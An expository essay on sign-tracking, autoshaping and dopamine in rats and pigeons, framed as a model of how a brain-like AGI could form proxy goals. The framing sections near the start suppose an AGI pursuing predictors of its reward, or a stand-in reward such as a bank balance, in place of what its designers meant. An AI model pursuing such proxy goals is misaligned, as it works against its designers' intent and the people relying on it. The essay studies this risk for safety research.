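# Sign-tracking and conditioned reinforcement as models of how a brain-like AGI could form proxy goals

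## What does it mean for a predictor of reward to become a goal?

Sign-tracking is a learned behaviour in which an animal approaches and handles a signal for reward, even though this does nothing to bring the reward. In the usual demonstration, a metal lever slides into a rat's cage, stays for a few seconds and withdraws, and then food pellets drop into a dish elsewhere in the cage. The food comes whatever the rat does. After enough repetitions, some rats run to the lever each time it appears and press, sniff, nibble and bite it, as Heck, Quertemont and Anselme describe in *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* (2026).

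The lever can also partly take the place of a reward. Flagel, Clark and colleagues, in *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning* (2011), gave trained rats a port to poke their noses into. A poke made the lever appear briefly but never produced food. The rats still poked this port more often than a second port that did nothing. Psychologists call a cue a conditioned reinforcer when its past pairing with reward enables it to strengthen or sustain whatever behaviour produces it.

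The rat now approaches, chews and works for a lever that has only ever predicted food. Whether the lever has become one of the rat's goals depends on what "goal" means, since the word covers several different states and gnawing a lever is compatible with most of them. The question also matters for artificial agents, because one that learned as animals do might come to pursue the signs of what its designers rewarded and lose interest in the thing itself.

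### Two kinds of learning

In Pavlovian learning an animal learns that one event predicts another, while in instrumental learning it learns that its own action produces an outcome. *Lecture 9* of a course in theoretical neuroscience (Braun, 2020) describes the first as passive and the second as active. The animal comes to expect reinforcement in both, but it simply experiences the reinforcement in the first and procures it in the second. The lever procedure is Pavlovian because the food does not depend on what the rat does, and the nose-poking is instrumental because the lever appears only if the rat pokes.

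Pavlovian and instrumental learning are harder to separate in experiments than in theory. An animal that presses a lever for food also sees the lever just before the food arrives, so the sight of the lever can become a Pavlovian signal. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* (Lewon and Domjan, 2026) argues that every instrumental procedure allows this sort of Pavlovian learning. An observer therefore cannot tell which kind of learning is behind a rat's lever pressing just by watching it.

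Food is a primary reward, or unconditioned stimulus (US), because it matters to a hungry rat without any training. The lever is a cue, or conditioned stimulus (CS), which starts out neutral and matters only because of what it predicts. A primary reward satisfies a drive, an inbuilt need such as hunger, whose strength changes over time. A rat that has just eaten its fill has little interest in another pellet, and one of the more informative tests is whether its interest in the lever also falls.

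### How a cue acquires value

The best-known formal account comes from Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner (1972), in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*. Its central idea is that animals learn from surprise. Let $V$ stand for the reward that the animal expects when it sees the cue, and $r$ for the reward that arrives. After each trial the expectation changes by

$$\Delta V = \alpha\,(r - V)$$

where $\alpha$, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the reward prediction error. Suppose that a delivery of food counts as 1 and that $\alpha$ is 0.5, which is fast for a real animal but keeps the arithmetic short. On the fourth trial the experimenter withholds the food.

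| Trial | $V$ before | Reward $r$ | Error $r - V$ | $V$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0 | −0.875 | 0.4375 |

The error shrinks as the food becomes expected, and learning slows with it. When the food fails to come, the error turns negative and the value halves. If several cues appear together, the rule subtracts the sum of their values from the reward. If a tone is added to a lever that already predicts the food perfectly, the tone gains no value because the error is zero. Experimenters observe this effect and call it blocking. A cue therefore gains value only if it predicts reward that the other cues did not.

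The rule leaves out two things that bear on whether a cue can become a goal. It treats a whole trial as one step, so it can't represent the moment when the lever appears and the prospect of food suddenly improves. Later theories count that improvement as a prediction error too, and PVLV, a model of the brain's reward learning by Randall O'Reilly and colleagues, has a separate mechanism for it. The rule also leaves out hunger, because $V$ is a running record of past rewards and has no term for whether the animal wants food now.

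The third feature is that the rule doesn't specify what the animal does with $V$. One rat might treat a high value as information and wait by the dish, while another might go and bite the lever. Meyer, Lovic and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience*, distinguish a "cold" cue, which only informs, from a "hot" one, which also motivates. A hot cue attracts the animal, the animal will work to get it, and its presence spurs the animal to seek the reward itself. The property that makes a cue hot is called incentive salience. Flagel and colleagues found that rats that went to the lever and rats that went to the food tray learned at the same rate, yet the lever was a stronger conditioned reinforcer for the rats that approached it. A number that predicts reward therefore doesn't necessarily measure how much the animal wants the predictor.

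### Brain-like AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, a machine with the full range of human intellectual competence. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, uses "brain-like AGI" for a hypothetical AGI that runs on learning and cognitive principles similar to the human brain's. The idea rests on dividing the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem, as described in *Two subsystems* (Byrnes, 2026), the third post of the series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume and includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its outputs are random and useless at first, and it acquires its skills and knowledge within the animal's lifetime. The Steering Subsystem is basically the hypothalamus and brainstem. The genome specifies it, and it does not learn from scratch. Among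 its other jobs, it sends reward signals to the Learning Subsystem, such as negative signals for pain and positive ones for eating when hungry.

The Steering Subsystem can react when something nutritious reaches the mouth, but it has no direct access to concepts such as debt or popularity, and presumably none to levers. The animal's thoughts about levers, and any desire for one, belong to the learned part of the brain. Byrnes therefore distinguishes innate drives from explicit goals such as getting out of debt, which develop through a long interaction between those drives and what the person has learned.

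In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes predicts that the programmers of a brain-like AGI would have a "reward function slot" in their source code and could put whatever they liked into it. A company might put in a drive to increase its bank balance. The large learning system attached to that slot would then learn from experience what tends to increase bank balances.

Nobody has built a brain-like AGI, and perhaps nobody will need to. An essay in Asterisk that is sympathetic to Byrnes concedes that if large language models turn out to be enough for general intelligence, this picture of the brain would have little relevance to AI safety. The neuroscience is also disputed. Byrnes expects most evolutionary psychologists to reject the claim that the cortex learns from scratch, and O'Reilly to accept most of it.

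Animals are relevant because they are the only working examples of the design. If their reward learning makes predictors of reward attractive, a machine that runs the same algorithm could develop the same tendency. But a rat may bite a lever because of feeding reflexes in its Steering Subsystem, which a programmer would have no reason to copy. A finding about rats applies to such a machine only to the extent that it results from the learning algorithm, and that extent is often hard to determine.

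### Instrumental, terminal and proxy goals

An agent pursues an instrumental goal as a means to something else and a terminal goal for its own sake. A person who queues for a concert ticket normally wants the ticket instrumentally, so if the concert is cancelled, they no longer have a reason to queue. In an example from Byrnes, an AGI trying to invent a better solar cell may seek out surprises because it has learned that they help with inventing, or because its designers gave it an innate drive for curiosity. From outside, the two cases could look alike for a long time.

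A proxy goal is a goal to get something that accompanied reward in training, rather than what the reward was meant to secure, so whether a goal is a proxy depends on its history. (For a rat, "meant" is shorthand. Evolution has no intentions, but hunger exists because eating kept the rat's ancestors alive.) A rat that sought the lever and gave up the food would have a proxy goal in this sense.

A proxy goal can arise in two ways. The first is through the choice of primary reward. The Asterisk essay explains that evolution could not simply reward survival or reproduction, because those signals would arrive far too late to teach an animal anything. Brains instead reward food, warmth and play, which stand in for survival and reproduction. A designer who rewards a rising bank balance in the hope of getting a useful company has also chosen a stand-in, possibly a bad one. The second way is through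 learning, when a predictor of the primary reward, such as the lever, becomes a goal itself. This could happen even if the designer had chosen the reward function perfectly.

A strong pull towards a cue may also not amount to a goal. Heck and colleagues contrast incentive salience with desires, which an agent can pursue or hold back as circumstances require. Incentive salience requires neither deliberation nor awareness, and it can drive an agent to pursue a cue at the expense of its health. An agent with a goal in the fuller sense plans how to achieve it and finds another way if the first is blocked. Running to a lever does not by itself show that a rat is planning in this way.

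### Four tests

Experiments on animals supply four tests of what a valued cue has become.

1. Will the agent work for the cue alone?
2. Does it pursue the cue when this costs reward?
3. Does the value survive when the reward is no longer wanted?
4. Does it survive when the cue no longer predicts reward?

The rats in Flagel and colleagues' nose-poking experiment pass the first test. Poking was a new action that produced only the lever, so a reflex to approach levers does not explain it. But the rats may have wanted the lever as a means to food, just as people work for tickets and banknotes because of what they can exchange them for. Food had regularly followed the lever in training, and poking for the lever was the only way the rats could try to get it.

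In the second test, touching the cue cancels the reward. Lewon and Domjan describe an experiment by Williams and Williams in which a key lit up for six seconds and grain followed, unless the pigeon pecked the key. All ten pigeons trained this way from the start came to peck the key, and nine persisted. The Rescorla-Wagner rule could explain this persistence without a preference for the key over the grain. A pigeon that pecks on half the trials still gets grain on the other half, so the value of the key stays around 0.5. If that value is enough to trigger pecking, the bird will keep pecking without ever having compared the key with the grain. Evidence of a preference would have to include some sign that the bird had learned that pecking cancels the grain.

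The third test, outcome devaluation, makes the reward itself unwanted. The experimenter feeds the animal to satiety or pairs the food with illness, then presents the cue without food so that the animal cannot simply learn a new value for the cue. If the cue is only an instrumental goal, the animal should stop approaching it. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* reports that the approach survives, although *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model of sign-tracking* mentions later work that contests such findings. Even if the approach clearly survived, the result would be ambiguous. $V$ records past rewards, not present wants, so it stays high after a large meal until new experience lowers it. *The Nature of Phenotypic Variation in Pavlovian Conditioning* also raises the possibility of a habit, a direct link from the sight of the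 lever to the response that involves no thought of food. An agent could therefore keep approaching the lever because it has not updated a stored value or a habit, even if it does not care about the lever itself.

In the fourth test, extinction, the cue keeps appearing but the reward stops. The simple rule predicts that the cue's value will fall with each trial, so the test measures how long the behaviour lasts. Heck and colleagues cite evidence that sign-trackers go on approaching the cue after the food has stopped, while goal-trackers, the rats that wait at the dish, adjust more readily. Persistence might mean that the cue now matters in its own right, but it might equally mean a low learning rate or a reasonable suspicion that the food will come back. If the behaviour stops, that is also hard to interpret, because an agent can pursue something as a terminal goal and later stop valuing it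 through further learning.

Each test leaves another explanation open, and which one depends on the test. A fixed habit may survive devaluation, but it can't explain a new action that the animal learns in order to obtain the cue. An instrumental goal can explain the new action, but it should disappear once the animal knows the reward is worthless. The evidence would be much stronger if an agent learned a new way to get the cue after the reward had lost its value and the cue had stopped predicting it, and gave up something else it wanted to get the cue.

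Even this agent might be acting on an outdated estimate of the lever's value, if that estimate can itself reinforce new actions. To test this, we could give the agent every opportunity to work out that the food is worthless and that the lever no longer leads to it, then see whether it stops pursuing the lever. A planning agent might be able to make that correction. If an agent never does, it is hard to say how its outdated estimate differs in practice from a terminal goal.

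## Why do animals approach a cue instead of the food it announces?

Pavlov restrained his dogs to measure their saliva, so they could not approach the signal for food. In the 1930s Karl Zener rang a bell before feeding dogs that were free to move. Meyer and colleagues recount that some dogs made a small movement towards the bell and then backed up to eat, while others glanced at it and fixed their eyes on the food pan. Approach to a cue became a major subject of research only after 1968, when two psychologists came across it while looking for an easier way to train pigeons.

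### Pecking a lit key

Paul Brown and Herbert Jenkins wanted to know whether pigeons would learn to peck a key without shaping, then the usual laboratory method, which rewards closer and closer approximations to a peck. In *Auto-shaping of the pigeon's key-peck* (1968), they lit a small key for eight seconds and then gave grain, whatever the bird had done. Lewon and Domjan report that 68 of the 70 pigeons pecked the key within 160 trials, and most of them first did so between trials 20 and 40. Pecking did not reliably develop when the light came after the grain, or when light and grain came at unrelated times. The procedure became known as autoshaping.

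The pecks also resembled feeding. Jenkins and Bruce Moore (1973), in *The form of the auto-shaped response with food or water reinforcers*, found that pigeons struck a key that signalled grain with short, sharp pecks. When the key signalled water, they made slower contact and movements like those of drinking. Birds that were both hungry and thirsty showed the same difference when one key signalled food and another signalled water, so their state of need could not explain it. Lewon and Domjan describe the first autoshaping experiment with levers, in which rats licked and gnawed a lever that signalled food, but mostly sniffed and pawed one that signalled rewarding electrical stimulation of the brain.

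In a small chamber, an animal loses very little by visiting the cue. Hearst and Jenkins's monograph *Sign-Tracking* (1974) describes an arrangement in which pigeons lost food by doing so. The box was about six feet long, with the light well away from the grain hopper, and the grain was available for only a few seconds. When the light came on, the pigeons ran to it, pecked it and hurried back to the hopper, often too late to get all of the grain.

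### Could the pecking be an accident?

One explanation is accidental reinforcement, which does not require the pigeon to be attracted to the light. A pigeon in a box pecks at many things, and if it happens to peck the key just before the grain arrives, the grain might reinforce the peck even though the peck did not produce it. B. F. Skinner had used this idea to explain the odd rituals of pigeons fed at regular intervals.

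Accidental reinforcement cannot explain a bird's first peck, because food can only strengthen something the bird has already done. Brown and Jenkins therefore looked at when the first peck occurred, and found that pairing the light with food brought it on. Trained pecking also tends to fade once food no longer depends on it, although accidental reinforcement should maintain it. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* reviews experiments in which pigeons learned to peck for food and then received it whether or not they pecked. In many of these experiments, pecking declined, often to nearly nothing, even though the last pecks of training had come just before food.

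Williams and Williams (1969) ran a harder test, in which a peck cancelled the grain. Under this schedule, known as omission training or negative automaintenance, grain never directly follows a peck, so it cannot reinforce pecking by accident. Yet nearly all of the birds that began on this schedule kept pecking. Birds that had previously received food after pecking slowed down slightly when they were moved to it, but went on pecking for over 1,000 trials. The birds lost a good deal of food by pecking. *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, which models the experiment on a computer, notes that only one pigeon collected more than 90% of the available grain. In the model, pigeons that could not refrain from pecking lost almost half of the 50 rewards in each session.

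The pigeons did respond to losing grain, however. In *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, Schwartz and Williams (1972) gave each bird two kinds of trial. A peck cancelled the grain when the key was red but had no effect when it was white. The experimenters matched the frequency of grain on white trials to what the bird had earned on red trials. All eight birds pecked the white key more. The Rescorla-Wagner rule assigns the same value to two cues that food follows equally often, so the difference must have come from the effect of pecking on the grain.

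Schwartz and Williams offered a reason why omission reduces pecking without ending it. In *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon* (1972), they separated pecks by how long the beak stayed on the key. The first pecks were short under every procedure. Whether short pecks were rewarded did not affect how often they occurred, but long pecks did respond to reward. Schwartz and Williams proposed that short pecks are part of the pigeon's normal feeding pattern and that food directly increases them, whereas long pecks depend on their consequences.

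Researchers disagree about how much pecking eventually remains. *Negative automaintenance omission training is effective* (2006) fitted a model to pigeons' records and estimated that their rate of pecking under omission would settle close to the operant level, the rate at which birds peck without any training. The persistence would then be temporary, which is less interesting than pecking that never stops, though it could still last a long time and make the bird miss many meals.

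The argument from the first peck also has a gap. Wessells (1974), in *The effects of reinforcement upon the prepecking behaviors of pigeons*, filmed three birds and scored the film in slow motion. Before each bird began to peck reliably, it turned towards the lit key and moved closer to it increasingly often, and these movements frequently came shortly before the grain. The grain could therefore have reinforced approach, and a pigeon that walks up to a small bright disc is quite likely to peck it. Wessells then made approach cancel the food for two pigeons that already pecked on nearly every trial. Their approaches fell to zero, even though grain still followed the light whenever they kept away.

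This result comes from only two birds, and an approach also switched the light off at once, so the birds lost the cue as well as the food. But it makes it hard to dismiss reinforcement altogether. Omission training rules out accidental reinforcement of the peck, but standing near the key could easily still be reinforced by accident.

### Rats that stop pressing but stay at the lever

A switch behind a key or lever registers only contact firm enough to move it. In *An omission procedure reorganizes the microstructure of sign-tracking while preserving incentive salience*, Chang and Smith (2016) used video to look for behaviour that the switch would not register. Ten rats first had 12 sessions in which one lever came out for ten seconds before a little sugar solution, while a second lever signalled nothing. For the next 12 sessions, pressing the first lever cancelled the sugar for five rats,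 the omission group. Each of the other five received sugar whenever its partner in the omission group did, regardless of its own behaviour. The table compares behaviour towards the first lever at the end of training with the average during the second phase.

| Measure | Change in omission rats | Change in control rats |
|---|---|---|
| Lever presses recorded by the switch | −71% | −22% |
| Biting and grasping the lever, from video | −87% | −47% |
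| All approach and contact, from video | −41% | −40% |

The omission rats had changed what they did at the lever. Bites fell from 77% of their responses to 17%, while sniffs rose from none to 27% and turns of the head towards the lever rose from 5% to 25%. The rats did not switch to waiting for the sugar. During the ten seconds the lever was out, they spent only about 12% of the time in the food cup, about the same as when the other lever was out.

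Chang and Smith interpret this as an attraction that persists while its form changes. That is plausible, but sniffing did not cancel the sugar, so a rat could stay beside the lever and still collect its reward. Its continued approach was therefore not against its interest, unlike a pigeon's peck. They acknowledge that they never withheld the reward for approach. When Wessells did this with his two pigeons, approach disappeared. The rats' lever presses may be more telling, because the omission rats never gave them up entirely, although Chang and Smith allow that habit could explain this.

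In a larger experiment, reported in *Behavioral microanalyses refine sign-tracking characterization and uncover different response dynamics*, Townsend and Smith (2025) trained 40 rats, then gave half of them five sessions of omission and the other half five sessions with no food at all. Lever presses declined in almost the same way in both groups, but video showed a difference that press counts alone would have missed. Most of the omission rats still directed at least 80% of their scored behaviour at the lever, whereas the rats that got no food had largely lost interest and spent the time on grooming and other things. The lever held the rats' attention while it still led to food on some trials.

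Townsend and Smith's measurements also suggest why rats find the omission rule hard to learn. A press counted only if it exerted 25 grams of force, so rats could bite or grab the lever vigorously without moving it far enough to register. The intensity of a rat's behaviour during omission did not correlate with the number of rewards it lost. A rat that gnaws the lever in much the same way on two trials may get its pellet on one and not the other. Some of what looks like a refusal to give up the lever could be uncertainty about which contacts cancel the pellet.

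### A substitute for food, or a way of foraging?

Pavlov's explanation was substitution, in which the cue comes to stand in for the food and the animal responds to it as it would to food. Jenkins and Moore's pigeons fit this very well, since they seemed to eat one key and drink the other. Substitution also explains why the pigeon in the long box runs to the light, as it would run to grain.

But animals do not always treat a signal for food as food. In *Auto-shaping in rats to the presentation of another rat predicting food*, William Timberlake and Douglas Grant (1975) used a live rat as the cue. Hungry rats approached it, sniffed it and made social contact, but did not try to eat it. In an experiment by Cleland and Davey that Lewon and Domjan describe, rats approached a light that preceded food, but explored the food cup when a clicker preceded the same food. This difference is hard to explain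 if each signal had simply become a substitute for the food.

Timberlake and Lucas (1985) gave pigeons food at regular intervals with no special signal. The birds came to direct movements at the wall and bob their heads, but they usually did not peck. This behaviour was too consistent across birds to result from chance reinforcement and too complex to be a copy of eating. When they put the food hopper in the floor at the centre of a large chamber, the birds circled instead, much as pigeons do when they search the ground for food. Timberlake and Lucas concluded that the behaviour probably develops from patterns typical of the species.

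On this view, expecting food activates part of an animal's innate foraging repertoire, and the animal's surroundings determine which part. Pigeons peck a small bright disc because they peck small conspicuous things when food is likely. Woodruff and Starr discuss a version called the learned-release hypothesis, in which the cue releases a motor pattern the animal already has. They also note that the evidence from adult pigeons is ambiguous, because these birds have approached and touched water all their lives, and their drinking movements towards a cue could reflect that experience rather than an innate pattern.

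A strict version of the inbuilt account, in which the cue triggers a fixed response, poorly explains Chang and Smith's rats, which switched from biting to sniffing when biting was penalised. A looser version, in which the response can change, can accommodate them. Timberlake and Lucas themselves found that consequences and past experience modified the pigeons' wall-directed behaviour, within limits. But the looser version is harder to refute, because almost any behaviour near a cue could count as part of foraging.

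### Attraction to the cue

In the incentive salience account, the cue becomes attractive, but the account doesn't specify what the animal will do when it reaches the cue. This fits the rats that stopped biting the lever but stayed beside it. It explains less well why pigeons peck at a cue for grain and sip at a cue for water, or why a clicker sends rats to the food cup. Explaining these details probably requires the foraging account. The two accounts are compatible, since an animal might go to a cue because the cue has become attractive, and then do there whatever its species does around food.

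Approach alone is not enough evidence for incentive salience. If the only sign that a lever attracts a rat is that the rat goes to it, then "the rat approaches because the lever is attractive" explains nothing. Researchers need to test separately for the other marks of a "hot" cue, such as the animal's willingness to work for it. Autoshaping and omission experiments alone do not establish incentive salience, but differences between individual rats, and the dopamine response that accompanies them, provide further evidence for it.

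### Does the animal prefer the cue to the reward?

The pigeons in Williams and Williams's experiment acted against their own interest by continuing to peck the key when pecking cancelled their grain, as did those in the long box, which left the hopper just when food was about to arrive there. Schwartz and Williams's eight birds had also learned something about the effect of pecking, because they pecked less at the key on which it cancelled the grain. Their remaining pecks need not mean that they chose the key over the grain, since each time a bird holds back, grain follows the light and renews the light's power to provoke a peck.

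An animal may keep responding to a cue without wanting it. In the experiment that introduced omission training, Sheffield cancelled a dog's food whenever it salivated at the signal. Lewon and Domjan report that a dog named Vicki continued to salivate over 800 such trials. Few people would infer that Vicki liked salivating better than eating, or that she wanted the signal for its own sake. Pecking looks more like pursuit, since the bird has to approach and aim at something, but pigeons would also persist under omission if the light merely triggered their pecking. A pigeon that wanted the lit key should also learn a quite different action to turn it on.

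## Why do some animals pursue the cue and others the food?

When rats are trained with the same lever and food, some run to the lever, some wait at the food tray, and many switch between the two. Researchers can therefore compare animals that have all learned that the lever predicts food but respond to it differently.

### How researchers classify the rats

Meyer and colleagues pooled records from 1,878 rats trained in nearly the same way, with the lever out for eight seconds before each pellet. They scored each rat in each session by averaging three numbers:

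$$\text{response bias} = \frac{\text{presses} - \text{entries}}{\text{presses} + \text{entries}}$$

$$\text{probability difference} = P(\text{press}) - P(\text{entry})$$

$$\text{latency score} = \frac{\text{time to first entry} - \text{time to first press}}{8}$$

Presses are lever presses, entries are tray entries, and only behaviour while the lever is out counts. $P$ is the share of trials on which the rat made the response at least once, and the times are averages in seconds. Each of the three numbers ranges from −1, for a rat interested only in the tray, to +1, for a rat interested only in the lever. Suppose a rat makes 60 presses and 20 entries, presses on 90% of trials and enters on 40%, and takes two seconds to reach the lever and six to reach the tray. The three numbers and the score are then all 0.5.

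That score would barely qualify the rat as a sign-tracker. Meyer and colleagues averaged scores from the fourth and fifth sessions and set the cut-offs at +0.5 for sign-trackers and −0.5 for goal-trackers, with intermediates in between. They classified 35% of the rats as sign-trackers, 35% as intermediates and 30% as goal-trackers. They acknowledge that the cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, but the scores formed two separate peaks by the fourth day, so the two types are not just the extremes of a single bell curve.

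A rat's tendency to approach either the cue or the food seems fairly stable. It lasted through 22 days of training, and rats that approached a lever for food were later more likely to approach a cue for cocaine. But hardship before weaning produces more sign-trackers, and the proportion varies between suppliers and even between batches from one supplier. When the cue is a sound, rats generally go to the food tray instead, so "sign-tracker" is best read as describing how a rat responds to a cue it can see and reach.

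### Dopamine while the rats learn

Phasic dopamine refers to brief bursts and pauses in the firing of the midbrain cells that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. Unexpected food sets off a burst. After training, the burst typically comes at the cue, and the food causes little response. A reward prediction error would behave the same way, since the cue still arrives unexpectedly but the food no longer does. One view is therefore that dopamine signals this error and drives learning about what predicts reward. The rival view is that dopamine gives the cue its incentive salience. The two views are hard to tell apart in most experiments because a cue usually becomes predictive and attractive at the same time.

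Flagel and colleagues used two lines of rats, bred over about 20 generations to move around either a lot or a little in an unfamiliar place. The active line consistently sign-tracks and the inactive line goal-tracks, although the breeders had not selected for behaviour towards levers. The two lines learned at the same rate, so if dopamine signalled how strongly the rats expected food after the cue, the signal should have grown equally in both.

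Carbon-fibre sensors in the core of the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the front of the brain that is important for motivated behaviour, measured dopamine in five rats of each line over six sessions. In the sign-trackers, the dopamine response to the lever grew and the response to the food shrank, as the prediction-error account implies. In the goal-trackers, the lever also triggered some dopamine release, but this response did not reliably grow, and the response to food persisted throughout training. Ordinary laboratory rats, six of them sign-trackers and five goal-trackers, showed the same two patterns, so the breeding is unlikely to have produced them.

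Flagel and colleagues then asked whether rats could learn without normal dopamine signalling. Before each of the first seven sessions, they injected some rats of both lines with flupenthixol, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors. The drug suppressed approach to both the lever and the tray while it was active, so they tested what the rats had learned in an eighth session, when every rat received only saline. The goal-trackers that had been on the drug now went to the tray about as much as undrugged goal-trackers did, so they had learned during the first seven sessions but had been unable to show it. The sign-trackers that had been on the drug still did not approach the lever, and they had not become goal-trackers instead.

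Flagel and colleagues concluded that dopamine is needed only for the kind of learning that makes a cue attractive, and so is not a universal teaching signal. The recordings involved few animals, but the drug test was larger and its result was clear. Its main weakness is that it compared the two bred lines, which differ in more than their response to levers. The active line has more frequent spontaneous dopamine release, is more sensitive to drugs that mimic dopamine, and has more of one type of dopamine receptor in a highly responsive state. The inactive line may be able to learn many things without dopamine, for reasons unrelated to goal-tracking.

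### Blocking dopamine after the rats have learned

An injection that reaches the whole body can also make a rat sluggish. Saunders and Robinson (2012), in *The role of dopamine in the accumbens core*, avoided this by infusing flupenthixol directly into the accumbens core of trained rats. After a dummy infusion, sign-trackers went first to the lever on 97% of trials. After the highest dose, they did so on 43%, and on most of the remaining trials they approached nothing. Goal-trackers changed much less, going first to the tray on 70% of trials instead of 78%. The drug did not reduce visits to the tray between trials, so the rats were not simply moving less.

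If blocking dopamine acted like a missing reward, it should lower the lever's value a little on each trial, and the rats should gradually approach it less. In a second experiment, Saunders and Robinson waited 35 minutes for the drug to take full effect before testing 11 sign-trackers. The rats' interest in the lever was already low on the first trial. When the same rats later stopped receiving food, their interest started at its normal level and declined over the session. The drug must therefore have weakened the pull of the lever without any new learning.

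Video of eight sign-trackers showed that they still turned towards the lever on over 90% of trials. Saunders and Robinson take this as evidence that the learned association was intact, which is plausible, although turning towards a lever doesn't show that a rat expects food.

These experiments are good evidence that dopamine helps a learned cue attract an animal in the moment, but they don't rule out that it also plays a role in learning. Dopamine could first train the lever's value and later be needed for that value to affect what the rat does.

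### Prediction error or incentive salience?

Heck and colleagues favor incentive salience. They argue that if dopamine only encoded prediction errors, it should follow the same course in sign-trackers and goal-trackers, since both learn that the lever predicts food. They also cite experiments in which silencing dopamine cells with light during the cue disrupted the learning of sign-tracking but not of goal-tracking.

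Roughley and Killcross (2019), in *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes in the acquisition of Pavlovian sign-tracking*, found that goal-tracking can depend on dopamine too. They compared two cues rather than two types of rat, using a stock in which more than 95% of rats sign-track to a lever. Half the rats learned that a lever came before food, and the other half learned that a train of clicks did. The clicks gave the rats nothing to handle, so they went to the food tray. The rats had seven sessions on a drug and then five without it. The drugs were flupenthixol, which blocks dopamine receptors generally, and two others, one that mainly blocks the D1 receptor family and one that mainly blocks the D2 family.

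| Drug | Receptors blocked | Learning to approach the lever | Learning to go to the tray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flupenthixol | D1 and D2 | Impaired | Impaired |
| SCH39166 | D1 | Impaired | Impaired |
| Eticlopride | D2 | Impaired | No impairment found |

The flupenthixol result for the tray depends on how one measures learning. If one counts only visits during the clicks, the rats seem to have learned normally under the drug, as Flagel and colleagues found. But rats also visit the tray at other times, and the drug had changed how often they did so. Roughley and Killcross therefore subtracted the visits made in the ten seconds before each train of clicks. This is reasonable because a rat that has learned about the clicks should visit more during them than before them. With the correction, the rats that had been on the drug started the drug-free sessions well behind the others and then caught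 up.

Roughley and Killcross tentatively suggest that rats need D1 receptors to learn that a cue predicts food, and D2 receptors to find the cue attractive. The evidence for the D2 claim is weaker because it relies on finding no effect of the D2 blocker eticlopride in groups of only eight rats. They also consider that rats prone to sign-tracking might treat the tray as a sign when there is no lever to approach, but then D2 blockade should have impaired both kinds of learning.

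They also cite work by other groups that fits poorly with either account on its own. Dopamine is critical when animals learn that one neutral event predicts another, even though neither is attractive. When Singer and colleagues covered the lever so that sign-trackers could approach it but not bite it, the rats' dopamine responses came to resemble those of goal-trackers. Part of the difference between the two types might therefore reflect what the animals do with their mouths.

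The accumbens core is active during both sign-tracking and goal-tracking. Gillis and Morrison (2019), in *Sign Tracking and Goal Tracking Are Characterized by Distinct Patterns*, recorded from single neurons there in eight rats. Many of the neurons that fired at the cue fired more when the rat then responded quickly or vigorously, whether it went to the cue or to the food. Activity at the time of the reward declined with training only in the sign-trackers, much as dopamine does. The sample was very small, and only 15 of the 58 neurons excited by the cue on the last day of training came from sign-trackers.

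Dopamine is probably involved in both learning and attraction. But it is puzzling that goal-trackers keep responding to food as if it were a surprise, even though they know it is coming. A computational model offers an explanation that still relies on prediction error.

### A planner combined with stored values

In *Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses* (2014), Lesaint, Sigaud and colleagues simulated rats that choose actions by combining two learning systems, one that plans ahead and one that stores a value for each object. The equations and settings used below come from *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model of sign-tracking* (2019).

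The model divides a trial into a few situations, or states. When the lever appears, the simulated rat can go to the lever, go to the tray or explore. The lever then retracts and food arrives. If the rat isn't already at the tray, it has to walk there before it can eat.

The planning system learns which state follows each action and which action brings reward. It uses this knowledge to work out the value $Q$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$:

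$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

$R$ is the learned reward for the action, and $T$ is the learned probability that the action leads to state $s'$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The system then compares each action with the best one available:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \max_{a'} Q(s,a')$$

The best action has an advantage $A$ of zero, and worse actions have negative advantages. Let the food be worth 1 and $\gamma$ be 0.8. A rat that goes straight to the tray eats on its third action, so this choice is worth $0.8^2 = 0.64$. Going to the lever first delays eating to the fourth action, so it is worth $0.8^3 = 0.512$. The advantage is therefore 0 for the tray and −0.128 for the lever, and a rat that relied on planning alone would favour the tray.

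The other system gives values to features of the environment, such as the lever and the tray. Each action is directed at one feature, $f$, and only that feature's value changes:

$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} V(f(s',a')) - V(f(s,a))$$

$$V(f(s,a)) \leftarrow V(f(s,a)) + \alpha\,\delta$$

This is the Rescorla-Wagner rule with an extra term for the value of the best thing the rat can turn to next. The prediction error $\delta$ can therefore be positive before any food arrives, and the lever gains value because food follows it.

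A single weight, $\omega$, between 0 and 1, determines how much each system contributes to the rat's choice:

$$P(s,a) = (1-\omega)\,A(s,a) + \omega\,V(f(s,a))$$

The rat usually chooses the action with the higher combined value $P$. The probability of each action is proportional to $e^{P/\tau}$, where a larger $\tau$ makes behaviour more random.

Suppose that training has left the lever with a value of 0.7 and the tray with 0.2, that $\tau$ is 0.15, and that the rat chooses only between these two. If we change only the weight, we get these results.

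| Weight $\omega$ | Combined value of lever | Combined value of tray | Chance of going to lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.087 | 0.010 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 0.286 | 0.100 | 78% |
| 0.9 | 0.617 | 0.180 | 95% |

The rat changes from a goal-tracker to a sign-tracker when the weight passes about 0.2. All three rats know the same things about the lever and the food, and they differ only in how much stored values influence their choice.

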